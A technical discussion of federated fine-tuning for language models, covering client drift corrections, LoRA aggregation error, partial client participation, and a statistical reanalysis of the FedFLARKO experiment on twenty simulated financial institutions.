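Li and colleagues reported that FedProx raised test accuracy by an average of 22 percentage points in highly skewed settings, using the small models of the time. FedProx also accepts unfinished work from slow devices, which FedAvg discards, so the pull towards the global model may explain only part of the gain. Banks with their own data centres have less need to accept unfinished work.

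Recent gains with language models are much smaller. In *Federated Customization of Large Models*, Ye, Ding and colleagues (2026) had ten clients adapt GPT-2 Medium (345 million parameters) to turn structured facts into sentences. They used prefix-tuning, which leaves the model frozen and trains a small network to produce a few vectors that precede each input. They skewed a restaurant dataset so that 80% of one client's examples described Italian restaurants, 80% of another's described French ones, and so on. In a broader dataset, 80% of each client's examples came from a single source. At this level of skew, FedProx improved on FedAvg by an average of 2% on the restaurant data and 1.5% on the broader dataset.

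When the same researchers varied the number of clients instead of the skew, FedProx gained only 0.2% to 1.0%, which fits the idea that its pull counteracts drift. However, each client made only one pass through its data per round, so there was little drift to counteract. On the broader dataset, raising the skew from 40% to 80% lowered the similarity between the clients' prefix vectors and their average only from 0.842 to 0.834, where 1 means the same direction.

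Corrections for client drift should help more when clients train longer between rounds, but in a test by Zhang and colleagues, all three corrections did worse than FedAvg. Clients fine-tuned LoRA adapters for Llama-3.2-1B on hospital notes, each to detect one of four conditions, such as liver disease. They made five passes over their local data per round for 30 rounds. FedAvg reached 80.8% accuracy, FedProx 78.3%, FedNova 80.2% and SCAFFOLD 49.5%, which is no better than guessing. FedProx might have reached a better model with more rounds, since its pull toward the shared model also slows useful learning, but 30 rounds are too few to tell. SCAFFOLD's accuracy is too low for slower learning to explain.

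Other comparisons show little or no benefit. In the LoRA experiments of *Personalized Federated Learning for Gradient Alignment* (2026), the average scores of FedProx and SCAFFOLD were within about one point of FedAvg's, a difference smaller than the variation the paper reports. *An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that FedProx lowered the success rate of a robot-control model from 97.5% to 94.25% under full fine-tuning. A consortium should therefore test these corrections against plain FedAvg rather than assume they help.

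The optimiser may be part of the reason. The formulas above assume plain gradient steps, but developers usually fine-tune language models with AdamW. It keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and uses the second to rescale the step. Banks with different customers build up different averages, so they would take different steps even if their current gradients were identical. Peng and colleagues call this optimiser-state mismatch.

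AdamW creates a particular problem for SCAFFOLD. To save computation in their experiments, Karimireddy and colleagues estimated a client's gradient by dividing the total change in its parameters by the number of steps and the step size. Under AdamW, that change is no longer proportional to the gradient, so the estimate can be badly wrong. This could explain the result on the hospital notes.

Peng and colleagues propose FedGaLore, in which the server extracts what the clients' squared-gradient averages have in common and returns it as a shared starting point for the next round. In their tests on film reviews, adding this step raised accuracy from 90.2% to 93.9% with a skewed split, but only from 94.5% to 94.8% with an IID split. The larger gain on the skewed split suggests that mismatched optimiser states do more harm when data are skewed. Sending the averages as well as the model update roughly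 doubles each client's upload.

### The averaging error specific to LoRA

LoRA adds its own source of error. Each client's adapter changes the model's weights by the product $BA$, but the simplest server averages the $B$ matrices and the $A$ matrices separately. Multiplying these two averages generally does not give the average of the clients' changes.

In the smallest possible adapter, $B$ and $A$ are single numbers. If one bank returns $(B, A) = (1, 1)$ and the other returns $(-1, -1)$, both products are 1, so the banks propose the same change to the model and the mean product is 1. But the server averages the $B$s and the $A$s separately. Both averages are 0, so their product is 0 and the change is lost.

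With matrices, and $\bar B$ and $\bar A$ for the averages, the missing part is

$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_k B_k A_k - \bar B \bar A = \frac{1}{K} \sum_k (B_k - \bar B)(A_k - \bar A).$$

Banks rarely return exact opposites, because they start each round from the same factors. Suppose they start at $(0.5, 1)$ and end at $(0.7, 1.2)$ and $(0.3, 0.8)$. The mean product is 0.54 and the product of the means is 0.50, so the averaging error is 0.04. If both factors drift twice as far, the error is 0.16, four times as much. Zhang and colleagues' bound on training error also depends on the product of the two drifts. Skew and long local training therefore increase the averaging error as well, but it disappears if either factor is identical at all banks.

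### Freezing or alternating the factors

FFA-LoRA, which several of these papers test, keeps $A$ identical across the banks by freezing it at its random starting values. The banks train and send only $B$, so the server's average is exact and the traffic falls by half. However, $A$ determines which input features the adapter can respond to, and training can no longer improve that choice.

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Finetuning of LLMs via Alternating Optimization of LoRA*, analyse a linear model with a rank-1 adapter. If the frozen $A$ does not point in the right direction, no choice of $B$ can bring the loss below a floor that grows with the squared sine of the angle between $A$ and that direction. In their experiment with a small digit-recognition network, where each client held only one or two digits, accuracy with a frozen $A$ levelled off at around 55%, and more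 rounds would not repair this. The restriction matters less for larger adapters, and with enough trainable parameters FFA-LoRA matched the other methods on language tasks.

In RoLoRA, which Chen and colleagues propose, the banks freeze $A$ and train $B$ in one round, then do the reverse in the next. The frozen factor is identical at all banks, so every average is exact. Each round still needs only half the usual traffic, and training updates both factors over successive rounds.

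They tested it on five English language-understanding tasks, dividing a fixed number of examples among more and more clients. These are the average accuracies in percent:

| Clients | Separate averaging of A and B | Frozen A | Alternating (RoLoRA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88.2 | 87.5 | 88.3 |
| 20 | 78.9 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| 50 | 70.7 | 76.5 | 85.8 |

With three clients, the choice of method made almost no difference. With 50, the gaps between methods were large, but each client also had far fewer examples, so the gaps cannot be attributed to skew alone. RoLoRA learned faster, and all methods ran for the same number of rounds, so part of its lead may come from speed.

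### Averaging the products themselves

The server can also average the products directly, but it may then be unable to send the result back in an adapter of the original size. Each bank's product has a low rank, $r$, but the average over $K$ banks can have a rank of up to $Kr$.

FLoRA combines the banks' factors exactly by stacking them into one larger adapter, but the server's message grows with the number of banks. FedEx-LoRA sends the separately averaged factors plus a correction to the frozen weights, and that correction is much larger than an adapter. Singular value decomposition, a standard but slow calculation, can instead find the matrix of rank $r$ closest to the combined update, but this discards the part of the update that a rank-$r$ matrix cannot represent.

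FLoRA-NA is a cheaper approximation by Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient and Accurate Approach for Aggregation in Federated Low-Rank Adaptation*. The server looks for mixing weights $P_k$ and $Q_k$ that make

$$\Bigl(\sum_k P_k B_k\Bigr)\Bigl(\sum_k Q_k A_k\Bigr) \approx \frac{1}{K} \sum_k B_k A_k.$$

With ten banks, the search has to find only twenty numbers for each such pair of sums, and the resulting adapter has the original size. In the scalar example, the weights $P = Q = (0.5, -0.5)$ turn the factors into 1 and 1, whose product is exactly the missing 1. With real matrices, the match is only approximate. In one timing test, the search took 1.3 seconds per round, while singular value decomposition took 19.8 seconds.

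Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, using ten clients with skewed data. The last two columns show how many rounds each method needed to reach 95% of its reported score, and how accurate the global model was.

| Method | Parameters each client sends (millions) | Parameters the server returns (millions) | Rounds | Accuracy (%) |
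|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate averaging | 0.78 | 0.78 | 412 | 72 |
| Frozen A (FFA-LoRA) | 0.39 | 0.39 | 387 | 65 |
| Stacking (FLoRA) | 0.78 | 7.8 | 492 | 74 |
| Correction to frozen weights (FedEx-LoRA) | 0.78 | 101.64 | 314 | 77 |
| Learned mixing weights (FLoRA-NA) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 283 | 81 |

The approximate method beat both exact ones, so accurate averaging cannot be the only thing that matters. Nguyen and colleagues attribute FLoRA's slow progress to restarting both factors in every round. They argue that FedEx-LoRA does worse because its correction goes into the frozen weights, where training $A$ and $B$ cannot adjust it. Stacking enlarges the server's message, which is a drawback in a large federation but would hardly matter with only three banks, where the message would only triple in size.

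*FedPA-LoRA* (2026) avoids the restarts by letting each client keep its own factors from round to round, while the server averages and aligns only their products. In *Beyond Parameter Aggregation*, Abourayya, Kleesiek and Kamp (2026) avoid averaging weights. Their clients answer a shared set of public prompts, and the server groups similar answers, picks a typical one from the largest group, and sends it back for the clients to train on. They calculate that a model with 405 billion parameters would need about 5 megabytes of traffic per round this way, compared with 1,000 to 5,200 for exchanging adapters. This method is risky for a consortium with skewed customers. If two banks recommend a bond and the private bank recommends something else, the server sends back the bond recommendation, even if the private bank's answer is right for its own customers.

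### Exact averages do not remove the effect of skew

Peng and colleagues' experiments help to separate the averaging error from the rest of the damage. They divided language-understanding tasks among 50 clients, five of which trained in each round, once with IID data and once with a Dirichlet partition at $\alpha = 0.5$. Averaging their results over four tasks gives these accuracies in percent:

| Method | IID | Skewed |
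|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 88.1 | 85.5 |
| LoRA, separate averaging | 80.1 | 74.6 |
| LoRA, frozen A | 88.0 | 81.8 |
| LoRA, stacking | 87.7 | 80.0 |

Both exact methods scored higher than separate averaging, with and without skew. But skew lowered their scores slightly more, by about six and eight points, compared with five and a half for separate averaging. The methods also used different optimisers, so the table does not perfectly isolate the effect of the averaging error. Still, if that error were the main way skew harms LoRA, the exact methods should have lost much less than separate averaging did.

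Peng and colleagues suggest that the low rank itself is part of the problem, because each client can only move within a few directions and different clients choose different ones. Full fine-tuning has no such limit and lost only 2.6 points. Zhang and colleagues point to a related effect that remains even when the average is exact. If the server adds two banks' adapters to the model, an input $h_1$ from the first bank's customers produces the output

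$$(W_0 + B_1 A_1)h_1 + B_2 A_2 h_1.$$

The last term applies what the second bank learned to the first bank's customers. It vanishes only if $A_2$ produces no output for their data. Dysco therefore assigns each client directions to which the other clients' data are least sensitive, and it raised FedAvg's accuracy on the hospital notes from 80.8% to 82.5%. If the banks described their customers in similar terms, fewer such directions would be available. The banks would also want to keep some of this overlap, since what one learns about cautious savers should help another advise its own.

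## How many clients train in each round, and which

Client drift occurs even if every bank trains in every round. When only some of the banks train in a round, the shared model also depends on which ones the server picks.

With IID data, the choice of clients for a round hardly matters. Any three of twenty banks have roughly the same mix of customers as all twenty, so their average gradient is close to the joint gradient, though somewhat noisier because it is based on fewer examples. With skewed data, a round without the private bank includes almost no rich customers, and the model moves towards what suits everybody else.

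### How much noise a partial round adds

Suppose the server draws a set $S$ of $m$ banks from $K$ equally weighted ones, without picking any bank twice in the same round. Over many draws, their average gradient equals the joint gradient. In a single round it misses by a mean squared distance of

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Bigl\lVert \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k \in S} \nabla F_k - \nabla F \Bigr\rVert^2 = \frac{\zeta^2}{m} \cdot \frac{K-m}{K-1},$$

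where $\zeta^2$ is the gradient dissimilarity defined in the previous section.

Let $d_k = \nabla F_k - \nabla F$ be bank $k$'s deviation from the joint gradient. If the draws were independent, averaging $m$ deviations would divide their variance by $m$, which gives the first factor. But the deviations of all $K$ banks sum to zero, so after the server draws one bank, the remaining banks deviate slightly in the opposite direction on average. The mean inner product of two different banks' deviations is $-\zeta^2/(K-1)$, and including these products gives the second factor. For example, if two of three banks train, their deviations sum to minus the third bank's, so their average is minus half of it. The squared distance from the joint gradient is then a quarter of the third bank's, which is $\zeta^2/4$ on average, as the formula gives.

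For 20 banks, of which four serve a rare kind of customer, the formula and a count of the possible draws give these values:

| Banks per round | Noise from skew | Rounds with none of the four |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00\,\zeta^2$ | 80% |
| 3 | $0.30\,\zeta^2$ | 49% |
| 5 | $0.16\,\zeta^2$ | 28% |
| 10 | $0.05\,\zeta^2$ | 4% |
| 20 | 0 | 0% |

The noise depends much more on the number of clients in a round than on the participation rate. In one experiment, *FedSubMuon* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2026) trained only 3% of 738 clients per round, which is still 22 clients, and the noise is $0.04\,\zeta^2$. When three banks out of twenty train, the participation rate is 15%, but the noise is seven times as high for the same $\zeta^2$.

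Small batches of examples add noise that is separate from the effect of differences between clients, and the convergence proof by Abourayya and colleagues has a term for each. Fewer clients per round usually also means fewer examples per round, so batch noise rises even if the data are IID. A lower score with fewer clients is therefore not enough to show that skew caused the drop. To show that, researchers would have to repeat the IID control at each participation rate.

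In the earlier example with two banks and one weight, the model takes one step of size 0.1 per round and stays at the joint optimum of 3 if both banks train. If the server instead picks one bank at random each round, the model keeps moving around 3 with a standard deviation of 0.51, which adds 0.26 to the joint loss on average. Steps of 0.01 reduce the standard deviation to 0.15. The model's long-run average is still 3, so random sampling differs from drift, which moves the model away from the joint optimum.

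SCAFFOLD can in theory also remove this noise, because with ideal control variates no bank's step moves the model away from the joint optimum. But a bank that trains in 15% of rounds waits almost seven rounds between turns on average, and by then its control variate may be out of date.

### Three of twenty clients for 200 rounds

Spadea and Seneviratne simulated 20 financial institutions. In each of 200 rounds, the server picked three at random, and each trained for a tenth of a pass through its data (0.1 epochs). They chose these numbers to match the three full passes of a model they trained on pooled data.

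Each client has a 15% chance of being chosen in any given round, so over 200 rounds the number of times it trains has a mean of $200 \times 0.15 = 30$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{200 \times 0.15 \times 0.85} \approx 5$. At a tenth of an epoch each time, 30 turns make three epochs. But among 20 clients, the one with the most turns will typically have about 39 and the one with the fewest about 21, so the model trains nearly twice as much on one institution's customers as on another's purely by chance. The server could avoid this by shuffling a list of all the clients, working through it three at a time, and reshuffling when it runs out. Each client would then train exactly 30 times.

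It also matters which tenth of its data a client uses. If it draws a fresh random tenth each time, it will have used about 96% of its examples after 30 turns. If its software restarts the shuffle from the same random seed every round, it may train on the same tenth all 30 times. This mistake is easy to make because most training software is designed to run once from start to finish.

If four of the 20 clients serve a rare segment and each round selects three clients at random, 49% of rounds include none of the four. Their share of a round's average can only be zero, a third, two thirds or all. Over 200 rounds it averages out to about 20%, which matches their share of the federation, but there will probably be at least one run of six or seven rounds without any of them, during which the model may lose some of what it had learned about their customers.

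A model saved after the last round has no later rounds to correct the imbalance. There is a 49% chance that none of the four trained in the last round and a 12% chance that none trained in the last three. An institution whose customers are unlike anyone else's has a 20% chance of having trained in none of the last ten. Two runs that differ only in their random draws can therefore produce final models that work better for different customers. This makes it a problem to compare IID and skewed training with one run of each, because the skewed run's score depends more on the last few draws than the IID run's does.

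The remedies take little extra work. The server can average the global models from the last ten or twenty rounds, reduce the step size towards the end, or finish with a few rounds in which every client trains. It can also keep several late versions of the model and choose among them using each institution's validation score, which would work better than using the overall average because the rare segment has little weight in that average.

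The very short local training also helps. Spadea and Seneviratne had 23,784 training examples, or about 1,190 per client, so a tenth of a pass is only about 120 examples. With so few steps, a client can't drift far, and one unrepresentative round can't move the global model much.

Longer local training would need less communication but would make the sampling much more uneven. If each client made a full pass over its data whenever it trained, and the server ran 20 rounds instead of 200, total training would be the same, but each client would train only three times on average, with a standard deviation of 1.6. There would be a 57% chance that at least one of the 20 institutions never trained.

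### Experiments that vary participation

In *FedMABench*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested different participation rates on models that operate phone apps from screenshots. They divided 3,000 recorded tasks among 30 clients, fine-tuned LoRA adapters for Qwen2-VL-7B over 100 rounds, and varied only the number of clients per round. The table shows the percentage of single steps, such as a tap or a swipe, that the final model got right. The last row applies the sampling formula.

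| Clients per round | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps (%) | 41.1 | 45.4 | 44.7 | 44.1 | 43.9 | 45.7 |
| Noise, as a multiple of $\zeta^2$ | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0 |

Training three clients per round worked almost as well as training all 30, with a tenth of the computing. Wang and colleagues suggest that heterogeneity rises as more clients take part, which may cancel the benefit of the extra training.

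This explanation doesn't fit their experiment. They assigned these tasks at random and describe the dataset as homogeneous, so any skew was due to chance. Even with skewed clients, $\zeta^2$ depends on how the data are divided among all 30, so it stays the same whether three or thirty of them train. A larger group does contain more variety, but its average is closer to that of the whole federation. Full participation also did best, when it should have done worst if variety in the average were harmful.

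A simpler explanation is that three clients per round were already enough for nearly IID data. With one client per round, each client trained only about three times in 100 rounds, and on average one of the 30 never trained at all. The small dip between 3 and 15 clients may just be chance. The percentages fit one of the benchmark's test sets, which has 635 steps. If that set was used, the scores for 3 and 30 clients differ by two correct steps, and the lowest score in the dip is nine steps below the score for 3 clients. A companion experiment reports 56.1% for what appears to be the same setting, 3 clients out of 30. That is almost 11 points above the score in the table, a larger difference than any within the table, so the results support only the rough conclusion that one client per round was too few.

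*FLAME* (Le, Tran and colleagues, 2025) used client data with two levels of skew. Its model, OLMoE, is a sparse mixture of experts, whose layers contain 64 small networks called experts. A router sends each piece of text to at most eight of them, and clients with less computing power use fewer, down to one. When the server averages the clients' adapters for an expert, it gives more weight to clients that used that expert often. If only a few clients use an expert often and they miss a round, that expert learns little in that round.

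The researchers split instruction-following datasets among 40 clients with Dirichlet partitions and trained all of them, half of them or a quarter of them in each round. These are FLAME's scores on one of the datasets, AlpaGasus, averaged over four levels of computing power:

| Skew | All 40 clients | 20 per round | 10 per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild ($\alpha = 5$) | 30.0 | 28.0 | 26.7 |
| Stronger ($\alpha = 0.5$) | 29.9 | 28.3 | 26.7 |

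Training 10 of the 40 clients in each round instead of all 40 lowered the score by 3.2 points at both levels of skew. If noise from skew had caused the drop, the drop should have been larger with $\alpha = 0.5$. The formula also predicts little noise with 10 of 40 clients, only $0.08\,\zeta^2$. A more likely cause is less training, since a quarter of the clients do a quarter of the work in the same number of rounds.

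Le and colleagues also write that FLAME loses less than competing methods when participation falls. On AlpaGasus, that holds for clients with the most computing power but not for those with the least. With mild skew, FLAME's score for the clients with the least computing power fell from 21.3 to 16.8, while a basic method that gives every client a small adapter stayed around 11. FLAME started from a higher score and was still well ahead after the drop.

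In the FedSubMuon experiments, training fewer clients per round gave a better score. Chen and colleagues divided Dolly-15K, a set of instructions and answers, among 20 clients with $\alpha = 0.5$ and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The more accurate of their two methods scored 30.8 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with a reference answer, with two clients per round and 29.8 with ten, although the formula gives one-ninth as much noise with ten. When all 20 clients trained, most of the methods compared scored about the same.

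This is weak evidence for using fewer clients. Each score is an average of two runs, and in the same researchers' main experiment on this dataset, with 200 clients, the standard deviation between runs was 0.5 points. The test also used only summarisation tasks, which the researchers had removed from the training data. A model that fits the clients' joint training objective more precisely is not necessarily better at a task that none of them trained on.

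FedSubMuon also shows a practical drawback of leaving clients out. Every few rounds, the server merges the accumulated changes into the model and selects new directions for training. A client that missed some of these updates has to download and replay them before it can train again. In the more accurate version of the method, these catch-up downloads and other messages from the server made up more than 90% of all traffic.

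In *ParaBlock*, Wang, Cao and Chen (2025) report a clearer loss from partial participation. They fine-tuned Llama 3-8B on mathematics problems, with each client training one block of the model at a time. With ten clients that all trained in every round, the model solved 55.9% of the problems in GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics. With 50 clients, ten of them training in each round, it solved 53.9%. The original model solved 51.6%, so almost half of the gain from fine-tuning disappeared. Two other methods lost about one point each. In the larger federation, four fifths of the clients were absent from each round, but the same amount of data would also be spread across five times as many clients, and the experiment can't separate these two effects.

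None of these four experiments reports separate scores for clients with unusual data. An overall average could stay the same while the model became worse for a rare segment, so the good results with three clients per round are weak evidence that the model would work well for an institution like the private bank.

### Selection that favours some customers

Smaller steps or averaging over rounds reduce the noise from random selection. But a selection rule that systematically favours some clients changes the objective. If bank $k$ has an average weight of $q_k$ in the rounds' updates, then with small steps the global model approaches the minimum of $\sum_k q_k F_k$, even if the consortium agreed on a different objective. Training for more rounds doesn't correct this, because it brings the model closer to that minimum.

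Even picking banks with equal chances can do this when their datasets differ in size. The three banks have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If only one bank trains per round, FedAvg gives it a weight of one whatever its size, so each bank's weight averages a third over time. With two banks per round, the average weights are 0.51, 0.36 and 0.13. Partial participation shifts influence from the savings bank's customers to the private bank's. To keep the original weights, the server can multiply each participating bank's update by its intended weight divided by its chance of selection, without rescaling the weights to add up to one.

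**Preferring clients with high loss.** The server can have every bank report the current model's loss on its data, then train the banks with the highest loss. This often speeds up training early on, since those banks have the most room to improve. In the two-bank example, the savings bank has a loss of 4.5 at the joint optimum and the broker has 1.5, so the server would pick the savings bank. With small steps, the model would move from 3 to about 2.54, where both banks have a loss of 3.2, and then stay near that point. This minimises the loss of the worse-off bank, but the average loss is higher than at the joint optimum.

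A consortium that cares about fairness might choose this deliberately. But a high loss doesn't always mean that a bank needs more training. Its customers may be hard to predict, or its records may contain many errors, and then the server will keep choosing it without making progress. It would be better to compare each bank's loss with that of a model trained only on that bank's data, which shows how much room for improvement there is.

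The server can also stratify by population, grouping the banks by the customers they serve and drawing a fixed number from each group. If four banks serve the rare segment and 16 do not, it could draw one of the four and two of the 16 in every round, so every round would include the rare segment.

A plain average of the three would give the rare segment a third of the weight instead of a fifth, so this too would tilt the model, towards the rare customers. To prevent that, the server can give the rare bank's update a weight of 0.2 and the other two 0.4 each. The remaining noise is

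$$0.04\,\zeta_{\text{rare}}^2 + 0.30\,\zeta_{\text{other}}^2,$$

where each $\zeta^2$ now measures only the differences within a group. If the banks in each group have identical gradients, the noise is zero. If the grouping has nothing to do with how the banks really differ, the noise is $0.34\,\zeta^2$, slightly worse than the $0.30\,\zeta^2$ of a simple random draw. Stratification is therefore only as good as the groups, and a label such as "retail bank" may say little about what a model needs to learn. The four rare banks would also train in 50 of 200 rounds each and the others in 25, so their smaller datasets could be at greater risk of overfitting.

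**Uneven availability.** Which clients train sometimes depends on their circumstances. Phones may be available only while charging, and a small bank may have no spare computing capacity at the end of the quarter. Wang and colleagues chose three random clients per round in most of their FedMABench experiments to imitate users who are sometimes offline. Random absences add only noise, but real absences often depend on who the client is.

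Suppose the savings bank in the two-bank example is available in only half of the rounds, and the server averages the updates from whichever banks are present. With small steps, the model then settles at 3.6 instead of 3. The savings bank's loss rises from 4.5 to 6.5, and the broker's falls from 1.5 to 0.2. Weighting can help only if a bank is available in some rounds. Giving the savings bank's update double weight when the bank is present, without rescaling, would restore the balance, but those rounds would then move the model further and add noise.

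Slow clients can also harm the model by sending updates based on an old version of it. In another ParaBlock test with Llama 3-8B, Wang and colleagues delayed one client by three rounds, and the GSM8K score fell from 55.9% to 52.5%. With FedBuff, a method that lets clients send updates at their own pace, the score was 52.2% when two of ten clients had severe delays. Both scores are less than a percentage point above the model's score before fine-tuning. If a slow bank also serves unusual customers, the server must either use stale updates from that bank or rarely train the model on its customers' data.

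### Why a small consortium can often use every client

With three banks, training only two per round produces sampling noise of $0.25\,\zeta^2$ and excludes all of the third bank's customers from that round. Training all three removes the sampling noise and any selection bias, although drift remains. It also helps with confidentiality, because in a round with only two banks, each can subtract its own contribution from the average and work out the other's update.

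Full participation is practical even with 20 banks. In Spadea and Seneviratne's schedule, three clients send their adapters to the server in each round, but the server sends the new adapter to all 20. That makes 23 transfers per round, and training all 20 clients would raise the number to 40. For the four-billion-parameter model, each bank would send and receive 31.5 megabytes per round, or 6.3 gigabytes over 200 rounds, which is a small amount for an organisation with a data centre.

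Including every institution in each round does not have to increase the total amount of training. If all 20 institutions trained in each of the 200 rounds on 1.5% of their data, about 18 examples each, they would still complete three epochs. Each round would use about as many examples as before, but they would come from all the institutions, and the local models would drift very little because they would train so briefly.

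The main drawback is that each round lasts until the slowest bank finishes. The consortium can shorten the wait by agreeing on a small number of local steps that every member can finish in time. It can also set training hours in the contract, which would be impossible with a million phone owners.

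## FedFLARKO: twenty simulated financial institutions with skewed customers

The schedule of three institutions per round comes from the published experiment that most closely resembles the consortium of banks. Spadea and Seneviratne fine-tuned language models to recommend investments, using data from 20 simulated financial institutions with different customers, and repeated the training with IID data as a control. Their system is called FLARKO, and its federated version is FedFLARKO. Their published scores give little support to their most surprising claim, that the largest model they trained in the federation "thrives" on non-IID data.

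### Recommending three assets to one customer

Each prompt is about one customer on one date, and the question is which assets to buy for the next 180 days. The model must reply with an introductory sentence and a list of three ISINs, the codes that identify securities.

The prompt can include two knowledge graphs, which are lists of facts that each link two things through a named relation. One graph covers the customer's past trades, for example a sale of shares for €11,000 on 27 March 2020. The other covers the market, giving each asset's sector and industry, and its high, low, average and closing prices over ten-week periods. Spadea and Seneviratne tested the models with both graphs, with either one alone, and with neither, in which case a model had only the date and what it learned in training.

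FedFLARKO uses Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. It also trains an 8-billion-parameter model, but only on pooled data, because federated training of that model needed more computing power than was available. The training prompts fall on 24 dates between August 2019 and June 2021, and the test prompts on 14 dates between December 2021 and June 2022. The models are therefore tested on a later market period than they were trained on, as they would be at a real bank.

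### Training on good and bad recommendations

The models learned from examples with a label of good or bad, using a method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and named it after two psychologists who studied how people perceive gains and losses. Let $r$ be the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the current model gives to an answer and the probability that the original model gave it. The loss for that answer is

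$$\lambda_D\bigl[1 - \sigma(\beta(r - z))\bigr] \text{ if it is good}, \qquad \lambda_U\bigl[1 - \sigma(\beta(z - r))\bigr] \text{ if it is bad.}$$

Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, $z$ measures how far the model as a whole has moved from the original, and $\beta$ controls how quickly the loss responds. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ can make good or bad examples count for more.

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, $z = 0$ and both weights are 1. If training makes a good answer ten times as probable, $r$ rises from 0 to 2.3 and the loss falls from 0.50 to 0.44. Making a bad answer ten times less probable reduces its loss by the same amount. Because $\sigma$ flattens at both ends, answers whose probability has already changed a lot have little further influence.

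In FedFLARKO, an asset counts as good if the customer bought it within the next 180 days and it made a profit over that period. Every other asset counts as bad, including a profitable share that the customer did not buy. For each prompt, Spadea and Seneviratne created one answer listing up to 20 good assets and one listing up to 20 bad assets, so half of the 23,784 training examples are good.

These labels limit how much the institutions' data can conflict, because whether a share made a profit is the same for every institution and only the purchases can differ between their customers. Creating the answers in pairs should also give each institution about as many good examples as bad ones.

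### The institutions and the control

Each institution's random profile covers its customers' type (mass, premium, professional or legal entity), risk level (conservative, moderate or aggressive) and investment capacity (the amount a customer can invest).

The customers come from FAR-Trans, the records of one bank's Greek investors. FAR-Trans has four risk profiles and FedFLARKO has three levels, so Spadea and Seneviratne probably merged the two middle profiles, "income" and "balanced". Most customers have one of these two profiles, which call for different investment advice. An income customer wants very low risk, while a balanced one accepts that the value of the investment may fluctuate. According to Sanz-Cruzado and colleagues, the risk profiles of 7,141 customers and the investment capacities of 7,318 are also estimates, about a quarter of the total in each case. Two institutions that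 look very different by these labels may therefore have more similar customers in practice.

Spadea and Seneviratne describe the IID control in two ways. In one passage, they assign customers to clients at random, which is the right method. In another, the clients "receive uniform distributions" over the attributes. The two descriptions agree if this means that every client has the same mix of customers. If it means equal shares of each customer type, the control's population is very different from that of the real bank, where 64% of customers are mass, 31% premium, 5% professional and 0.1% legal entities.

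Equal shares would be impossible without repeating examples. Legal entities would have to supply a quarter of the 11,892 training prompts, or 2,973. FAR-Trans contains only 39 legal entities, which could supply at most 936 prompts at one each on 24 dates. The control may therefore have approximated equal shares or used the real mix. If its overall mix differed from that of the skewed setup, either the mix or the skew could explain the difference in scores.

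### Scores with and without skew

Three metrics measure the quality of the recommendations. Pref@3 is the percentage of answers in which at least one of the three assets is one that the customer bought in the following 180 days. Prof@3 is the same for assets that made a profit, and Comb@3 for assets that meet both conditions. Spadea and Seneviratne consider Comb@3 the most important, because a profitable recommendation is of little use if the customer ignores it.

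The table shows the best score, in percent, that each model achieved with any of the four kinds of input. The last column gives the difference in scores divided by its standard error, and is positive where the model did better with non-IID data.

| Model | Metric | Non-IID | IID | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Pref@3 | 35.2 | 41.1 | −1.2 |
| 0.6B | Prof@3 | 46.2 | 50.3 | −0.8 |
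| 0.6B | Comb@3 | 28.1 | 29.0 | −0.2 |
| 1.7B | Pref@3 | 39.1 | 40.1 | −0.2 |
| 1.7B | Prof@3 | 46.0 | 44.9 | +0.2 |
| 1.7B | Comb@3 | 25.1 | 28.5 | −0.7 |
| 4B | Pref@3 | 38.8 | 35.6 | +0.3 |
| 4B | Prof@3 | 61.8 | 57.0 | +0.6 |
| 4B | Comb@3 | 34.7 | 30.5 | +0.5 |

The two smaller models mostly did better with IID data, while the 4B model did better with non-IID data on all three metrics. Spadea and Seneviratne conclude from this that the 4B model benefits from skew. But none of the nine differences exceeds 1.2 standard errors, and researchers normally require 1.96 before they treat a difference as more than chance. Choosing the best of four scores also favours the noisiest scores.

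The 4B model also did better in the federation than on pooled data, with a best Comb@3 of 34.7% against 29.7%, but this difference is again only half a standard error. The 1.7B model scored 37.2% on pooled data and 25.1% in the non-IID federation. That difference is 1.9 standard errors, the closest to a clear effect in these comparisons, but this comparison does not separate the effect of skew from that of federated training in general.

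### Recomputing the comparison

The published standard errors show how many answers each score is based on. For a proportion $p$ among $n$ answers, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so $n = p(1-p)/\text{SE}^2$. The 4B model's best Comb@3 with non-IID data is 0.3469 with a standard error of 0.0680, which gives $n = 49$ and 17 correct answers. The IID score comes from 18 correct answers out of 59. The table below gives all the counts for the 4B model, with the non-IID result first in each cell and the difference in standard errors in brackets.

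| Input | Pref@3 | Prof@3 | Comb@3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both graphs | 22/68, 20/79 (+0.9) | 42/68, 45/79 (+0.6) | 16/68, 12/79 (+1.3) |
| Customer's trades | 19/49, 21/59 (+0.3) | 23/49, 26/59 (+0.3) | 17/49, 18/59 (+0.5) |
| Market data | 9/47, 12/52 (−0.5) | 12/47, 18/52 (−1.0) | 6/47, 8/52 (−0.4) |
| Neither | 11/48, 4/48 (+2.0) | 19/48, 8/48 (+2.6) | 11/48, 3/48 (+2.4) |

Three models, four kinds of input and three metrics give 36 such pairs. The non-IID score is higher in 19 of them and the IID score in 17. Four pairs differ by more than 1.96 standard errors, and the non-IID score is higher in all four. If skew made no difference, about two of the 36 pairs would differ by that much by chance. The largest difference is 2.6 standard errors, and there is about a 30% chance that 36 independent comparisons would include at least one that large by chance alone.

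One of the four is the 1.7B model's Prof@3 with both graphs, 46% against 35%. The other three are the 4B model's scores with neither graph. These are one result counted three times, because all three metrics use the same answers, and all 11 non-IID answers that contained a purchase contained a profitable one.

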